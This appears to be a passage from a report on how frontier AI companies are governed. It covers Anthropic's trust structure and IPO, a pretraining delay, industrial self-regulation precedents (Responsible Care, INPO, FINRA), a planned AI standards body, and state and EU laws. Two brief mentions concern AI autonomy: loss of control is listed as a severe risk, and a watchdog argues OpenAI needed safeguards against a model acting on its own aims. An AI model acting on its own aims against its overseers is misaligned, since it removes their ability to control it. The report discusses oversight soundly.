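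The trust's majority is less secure than it looks. One of its four seats was empty in October 2026, so it had chosen only three of the six directors then serving. The charter in force at the time let the chief executive break a tie (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The board's nominating committee can also reject the trust's choice for one designated seat and refer it to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

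Employees therefore have a formal vote on the guardians' choice, as well as the informal power that OpenAI's staff used in 2023. If they care mostly about their shares, this is the weakness that *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes, but if they joined because they worry about AI, they may check a careless trust better than investors would.

Investors may have some power over the trust too. Fried and Reiter report that a supermajority of stockholders can dissolve it and remove the directors it appointed. They call this a "kill switch" and consider it Anthropic's main advantage over OpenAI, because trustees whom investors can dismiss are less likely to do something ruinous. They concede that it also makes trustees less likely to impose an expensive safety measure. The charter did not include this power in early October, so loops inferred that it must be in the trust agreement,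 which was not public.

Fried and Reiter wrote in May, before the founders received their special share. If that share counts toward the supermajority, outside investors can't use the kill switch alone, since they have at most 49.9% of the vote. If the agreement requires 75%, the founders would need another 24.9 percentage points, or about half of the public shareholders' votes. The kill switch would then protect investors from the trust only when the founders agreed with them, and it would give the founders a way to remove a trust that opposed them.

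Anthropic's suppliers have no general vote, but they have other influence. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia, bought $26 billion of non-voting shares alongside the public offering. Some suppliers also have contracts that determine when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner (2026) describes these rights in *Anthropic After the IPO* but notes that their existence doesn't show that a supplier has used them to pressure the company.

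The listing also made Anthropic less dependent on these partners for now. It kept about $117 billion after fees, Zinner reports, and $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year after September 2026. A supplier that disliked a cautious decision could not quickly cut off its funding, as Google could have done to DeepMind. Over a longer period, Anthropic has to pay for about $900 billion of commitments, which it can hardly do without selling a great deal of AI.

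### A delay of at least six weeks

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic delayed it mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no incident had prompted the decision.

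Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company with a three-month lead, it is nearly half that lead. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project estimated the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop the rest of its research.

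Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to develop better ones. Lifland expects this to matter more if Anthropic keeps it up throughout the period when AI takes over AI research. The wait would then delay the full automation of that research by an estimated two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by an estimated two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians from very uncertain forecasts.

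The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will accept a commercial cost without a scandal or a legal order, which the larger companies have rarely done. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read the company's filing as a sign that it would not slow down on its own. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) claims that Anthropic has given up revenue or part of its lead many times for its mission, but also rejects a longer pause as infeasible and undesirable.

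The delay is weaker evidence for the trust. Amodei is a founder who shares control of the general vote, and he presented the delay as the company's own decision, so it may only show that its leaders wanted to be careful. A harder test would be if the founders wanted to release a model that the trustees thought was too dangerous. The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), so it would have to act through its directors. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule sending release decisions to the board.

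### What could Alphabet or Microsoft copy?

Alphabet could become a public benefit corporation fairly easily. Delaware requires a majority of shareholder votes, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold 52.7%, so they could approve the change once the board had proposed it. But the change would not achieve much by itself. Directors of an ordinary company can already put safety ahead of this year's profit if they give a business reason, and the people a public benefit corporation harms have no right to sue it for neglecting their interests.

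A trust that elected most of Alphabet's directors would meaningfully restrain the company's profit-seeking, but Page and Brin would have to give up control of a company worth trillions of dollars. Microsoft has no controlling shareholders who could hand over control. Its investors would have to vote to reduce their own power, and most of them bought their shares to make money. Anthropic set up its trust while it was still private and investors were eager to buy in.

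Alphabet could more plausibly give guardians power over Google DeepMind alone. The closest precedent is Ben & Jerry's, a subsidiary with its own independent directors inside a much larger company, Unilever. Unilever could eventually separate from its ice cream business, but Alphabet can't easily do the same with DeepMind because its search engine, cloud service and phones use the laboratory's models. Guardians of DeepMind would therefore have great leverage, which is a good reason to want them, but Google would probably refuse again because of it.

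In 2023, Microsoft's offer to hire all of OpenAI's staff helped defeat the company's board. Large investors and suppliers, such as Microsoft for OpenAI and Google and Amazon for Anthropic, could promise in advance to keep the servers running during a governance dispute and not to recruit the staff as a group. Competition law restricts agreements not to hire, so the promise not to recruit would need careful drafting.

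The most modest proposal is a board committee devoted to AI safety. Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked a group of experts about board risk committees in 2023 and found broad support. Anthropic has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. They know a lot about regulated industries and government, but neither is an AI researcher, so they would need expert help to judge a safety case.

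Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee already has broad powers to investigate. To restrain a launch, though, a safety committee would need a rule that the company can't release a model at a critical capability level without the committee's consent. At least one member would need to understand the test results, and all members would need to be paid in cash rather than shares, so that they don't lose money when they refuse consent. Neither Alphabet nor Microsoft would need a new legal form to make these changes.

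A safety committee at Alphabet would be easier to remove than OpenAI's. OpenAI promised California's attorney general that its Safety and Security Committee could halt releases, so OpenAI can't take that power away by itself. Alphabet's directors could abolish a safety committee at their next meeting.

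## When does self-regulation work, and when does it need law?

A company can abolish its own safety committee at any time, but it can't so easily change rules it shares with competitors. Under self-regulation, an industry writes such rules and enforces them on its members. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to try this for AI, and older industries offer some evidence of how well it works.

### Responsible Care

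In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls found that most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies suffered for careless ones. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a program that every member had to adopt. It contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. Members had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but could choose by how much. Chief executives signed a yearly self-assessment, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel companies that ignored the rules, but by the late 1990s it had never done so.

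King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used emissions that 3,606 plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, and gave more weight to more toxic chemicals. Big plants pollute more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others, so they calculated

relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions,

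where the expected figure is typical for a plant of that size, in that part of the industry, in that year.

Companies that polluted more than others in their part of the industry were more likely to be members. Members then improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did, by roughly a twentieth of a standard deviation a year. The gap was wider in total emissions, where non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990 and members' rose by less than two. Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so anyone who looked only at members would have seen pollution fall and might have credited the program.

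This does not prove that Responsible Care made its members worse. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left. Members may also have joined because they already found pollution hard to cut. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to address this by using factors that affect whether a company joins but not how much a particular plant pollutes. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make Dow more willing to join without directly affecting pollution from a Dow plant in Louisiana. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by 15.9%, which would cancel about four years of the industry's normal progress. In an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, they found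 an increase of 7–9% in some versions of the analysis and no clear effect in others. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but they did not find in either paper that members cut pollution more on average.

Responsible Care seems to have done better at preventing accidents than at reducing pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. Matching members with similar non-members gave a smaller estimate of 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 15%. One plausible reason for the difference between accidents and pollution is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while routine pollution mostly hurts the neighbors. An AI industry program might similarly do more to prevent the theft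 of model weights than harm to strangers.

The program did protect the industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company did less damage to the others after Responsible Care began. Together with the pollution results, this suggests that self-regulation can calm investors and the public without making the industry much cleaner.

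### Does outside certification help?

From 2005, Responsible Care required members to have an outsider certify their management systems. Andrew King had identified impartial checking as one condition for self-regulation to succeed, along with pressure from governments or campaigners and a forum for revising the rules. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites a government report that credited his work with Lenox for helping the program achieve its promise.

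Later studies are less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Both studies could have missed small benefits, but certification clearly did not greatly improve the program's results.

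One explanation is that the certifiers checked whether a company had a proper system for managing pollution, rather than how much it polluted. Another is that companies hired their own certifiers. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors whom factories chose and paid reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, when 59% actually did. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the factories reduced their pollution. The regulator could close these factories, so honest auditing might achieve less where no regulator has that power.

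### Peer inspection after Three Mile Island

The American nuclear industry built a much stronger system. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and gave it authority to oversee training and inspect their operations, according to CISAC's *Self-Regulatory Lessons From the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*.

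INPO sends experienced engineers, some on loan from other power companies, to inspect each plant about every two years. They watch people at work and give the plant a grade, which stays confidential within the industry. James Ellis, a retired admiral who ran INPO, attributes its success partly to these grades and to its focus only on nuclear safety. A poor grade embarrasses a chief executive in front of other chief executives and can raise the plant's insurance premiums. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

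INPO's power was clearest at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut down in 1987 after learning that operators slept on duty. INPO called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", and the president of the company that ran it resigned in February 1988, according to the campaign group TMIA. But INPO had criticized the plant for years before the shutdown without getting the company to fix it. King and Lenox, who borrow a description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", report that INPO twice gave its assessments to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

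Safety at American nuclear plants improved greatly after 1979. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to roughly one in 1990. But nearly every plant joined INPO at about the same time, so researchers have no comparable group of non-members, and the NRC was also tightening its own rules. The evidence that INPO worked is therefore weaker in design than the evidence that Responsible Care did not. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin liner. Neither INPO's inspectors nor the NRC's had found the damage.

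### When competitors want each other to be safe

Nuclear companies had good reason to care about one another's accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident does more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all American reactors must help pay. Devanney calls this a "suicide pact" and credits it with INPO's creation. But in 1979 an owner's share was at most $5 million per reactor, so fear of new regulation and plant closures was probably a stronger motive. A document published by the NRC emphasizes that the industry recognized that one company's actions affect all the others.

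Power companies also gained little when another plant failed, because they mostly had local monopolies. Suppose a safety measure at one company lowers the chance of an accident by Δp. An accident would cost another company s, through stricter rules or lost public trust, but would also bring it b in profit from customers who switch. The other company's benefit from the safety measure is

Δp × (s − b).

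In the nuclear industry, b was close to zero. With s at $500 million and Δp at one percentage point, each of the other companies would gain $5 million from the safety measure and would have reason to insist on it. AI companies compete for the same customers. If an accident at OpenAI cost Google $500 million through new rules but brought it $600 million in new business, Google would have no financial reason to help prevent it. Google would have a reason to help prevent a catastrophe that might shut down the whole industry, but companies may not worry enough about an event that has never happened.

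After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission considered recommending a version of INPO for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, wanted this in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010). The next year, the oil industry set up a Center for Offshore Safety, but placed it inside its main trade association, which lobbies against regulation. INPO had avoided that conflict by leaving lobbying to other organizations.

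### The Business Roundtable's statement

A shared promise may change very little if no inspectors check whether it is kept. In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, published a statement committing its signatories to serve customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The 181 people who signed included Tim Cook of Apple and Jeff Bezos of Amazon.

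For *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked signatories which person or body had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 companies that answered, only one said its board had. In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022), they examined the governance documents of 128 listed companies that had joined the statement. At the end of 2020, most still had guidelines that put shareholders first. Shareholders had filed more than 40 proposals asking companies to carry out the statement, and none of the companies accepted that it required any change.

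Companies can treat workers or neighbors better without rewriting their guidelines, so the guidelines do not prove that treatment stayed the same. But a chief executive who expected the promise to be costly would normally have asked the board first.

### A standards body for frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American organization that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. He suggested that the industry pay most of the cost, since the organization would need expensive experts and extensive computing power. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

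Hassabis modeled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private organization, but federal law requires nearly every broker who deals with the public to join it. The SEC approves its rules and hears appeals. FINRA inspects its members and can fine them or expel them from the business. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million for misleading customers and other failures. But it missed Bernard Madoff's enormous fraud, even though it inspected his brokerage.

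The AI companies first wanted a similar arrangement with federal oversight. In July, it looked as if the industry and the Trump administration might soon agree on one, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised the president against it (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*), and a draft executive order stalled. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more (李, 2026, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information).

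Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decided to set up an AI safety group, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on September 24 that they hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would support outside tests before a model's release, set rules for reporting safety incidents and certify independent auditors. 李 adds that it would also specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, which could help clarify the vaguely worded White House promises. The founders have not decided whether it would run its own tests or leave them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a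 Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they have also not defined its enforcement powers.

The table compares the plan with the older arrangements.

| | Outside inspection | Penalties | Shared cost of one member's accident | Regulator behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | None required | Expulsion, never used by the late 1990s | Damage to the industry's reputation | Ordinary environmental regulators, with no role in the program |
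| INPO | About every two years | Pressure from other companies, higher insurance costs | High, with little gain for competitors | The NRC, which can close a plant |
| Business Roundtable statement | None | None | Little | None |
| FINRA | Regular | Fines and expulsion | Some loss of public trust | The SEC |
| Planned AI authority | Outside tests likely, details unsettled | None announced | New rules for everyone, but new customers for competitors | None planned |

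The planned authority's greatest weakness is that companies could stay out or leave. A broker that leaves FINRA generally can't keep selling shares to the public, but a developer that disliked a test result could leave the AI authority and release its model anyway. The authority could publicize this, which might matter to a hospital or bank choosing a supplier, but probably not to most people using a free chatbot.

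Large customers and insurers could make leaving the authority more expensive. Amazon could require the authority's approval before offering a model on Bedrock, much as nuclear insurers expect plants to belong to INPO. But Amazon, Microsoft and Apple are not among the authority's founders. Microsoft's absence is odd, because it founded the Frontier Model Forum with the authority's three founders in 2023. 李 reports that the first round of assessments would probably not cover Meta or many developers of open models, though the authority might include them later if their models became capable enough.

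### Safety standards and collusion

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accuses the leading American laboratories of using safety to form a "cartel". A test that costs $20 million is a minor expense for Google but could keep a small competitor out of the market. The founders could also write standards that suited their own products, or agree to delay new models mainly to save money.

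A company can use an industry safety standard to hurt a competitor. In the 1970s, a manager at the leading maker of a boiler safety device also helped run the committee that interpreted the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler code. He helped write a letter suggesting that a device from a smaller competitor, Hydrolevel, was unsafe, and his company's salespeople used the letter to win customers. In 1982, the Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law.

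The most valuable thing an AI authority could do, setting a shared limit on research, might also look the most like collusion. In Gan's model of an AI race, such a limit brings far more safety than one company slowing down alone. But courts are suspicious when competitors agree to produce less or delay their products. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules also often restrict how trade associations can punish their members. FINRA has some protection from antitrust claims because the SEC supervises it. Federal backing would therefore help an AI authority compel membership and make it legally safer for members to agree on costly limits.

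Google still wants some government involvement. It proposes an industry-funded organization supervised by the government, according to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026). Before releasing a significantly more capable model, developers would certify to this organization that they had met the requirements. The government would have no general power to block a release. Anthropic wants an agency that could block a model if it posed a significant risk of catastrophe. OpenAI wants a stronger CAISI but does not address whether CAISI should be able to block a release. Meta rejects any review before release, arguing that even a month's delay could cause the United States to lose its lead. Microsoft's position dates from 2023, when it proposed that a new regulator license powerful models.

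### Laws that turn promises into duties

American states have started to make companies' promises enforceable. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than a set amount of computation to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law covers risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in one incident. Companies must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, which matters because the state does not routinely inspect the companies.

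New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and requires large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, the first such state requirement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The planned AI authority is meant to certify auditors. If Illinois accepted its certificates, the companies would help decide who was qualified to audit them.

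In the European Union, the AI Act sets legal duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains one way to meet them. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, while Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that it complies. For the most capable models, signatories must assess severe risks, write a safety framework and, in most cases, use independent outside evaluators. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models in August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model.

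| | What companies must publish | Who checks | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | The attorney general, using reports to the state and information from employees | $1 million per violation |
| New York | A safety framework and information about new frontier models | The attorney general and a new state office | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
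| European Union | Summaries of the framework and model report where needed; the full versions go to the Commission | The Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Alphabet had about $403 billion of revenue in 2025. As a share of that, California's maximum fine is

$1 million / $403 billion ≈ 0.00025%.

Alphabet takes in $1 million, the amount of the maximum fine, about every 78 seconds. The equivalent fine for somebody who earns $60,000 a year would be 15 cents. If breaking a promise let Alphabet launch a product a month earlier and earn an extra $100 million, it could pay the maximum fine 99 times and still profit.

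The largest fine Alphabet could face under the EU's AI Act would be about $12 billion. The Commission rarely imposes the maximum. In 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, about 1% of Alphabet's yearly revenue, when the law allowed 10%. But even a tenth of the AI Act's maximum would be more than a thousand times California's fine. An order to withdraw a model could cost even more.

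The American laws also have effects that do not depend on the size of the fine. A state lawsuit would bring out company documents and attract press coverage. Because California requires companies to follow their own frameworks, shareholders would also find it easier to sue directors who knowingly ignored one.

### Do companies promise less when promises bind?

A company that may have to defend its safety framework in court has a reason to make it vague. California specifies which subjects a framework must cover, such as thresholds, safeguards and the security of model weights, but lets each company set its own thresholds. A company that promises to stop at a low level of danger takes on more legal risk than one that promises to "consider appropriate measures".

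In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework for California's law and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Two months later it rewrote the voluntary policy and dropped its promise to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. Anthropic mainly blamed competition and the lack of government action. The timing also fits the worry that law discourages ambitious promises, although California's law did not require the policy that contained the dropped promise.

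Companies were weakening their promises before these laws existed. In April 2025, five months before California's governor signed SB 53, OpenAI changed its policy to allow itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar ones. Competition explains that change better than law does. A $1 million fine also seems too small to make a large company promise less, though its lawyers may worry more about resulting lawsuits.

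The laws also seem to have broadened some frameworks. The European code lists four severe risks that signatories must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Google added manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the code appeared. Microsoft added manipulation and loss of control five months later, though it has not published a threshold for either.

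Vague wording can also make a binding promise hard to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model acting on its own aims because OpenAI had rated its hacking ability as high. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. As the framework's author, the company was best placed to say what it had meant, and it said it had intended those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

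Lawmakers can reduce this problem by setting minimum standards themselves, but companies lobby over those too. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned the release of AI models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After the technology industry objected, the governor negotiated a version that dropped the ban and cut the fines by 90%.

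Audits could also reward vague promises. Google wants auditors to begin by checking whether a company followed its own stated process, according to Pielemeier and colleagues. A company with a loose process could pass an audit that a company with a strict one would fail. Such audits resemble the certification that had no measurable effect on the chemical industry. Anthropic's proposal to assign assessors at random is closer to the experiment in Gujarat, though it would work best if the assessors measured how dangerous a model was as well as checking the paperwork.

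The state laws may not last. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could replace them with a weaker national law. Pielemeier and colleagues report that Anthropic opposes replacing them unless the national law is at least as strict as its own proposal. OpenAI would treat the state laws as a step toward a national standard and wants them all to require a public framework, incident reports and independent audits.
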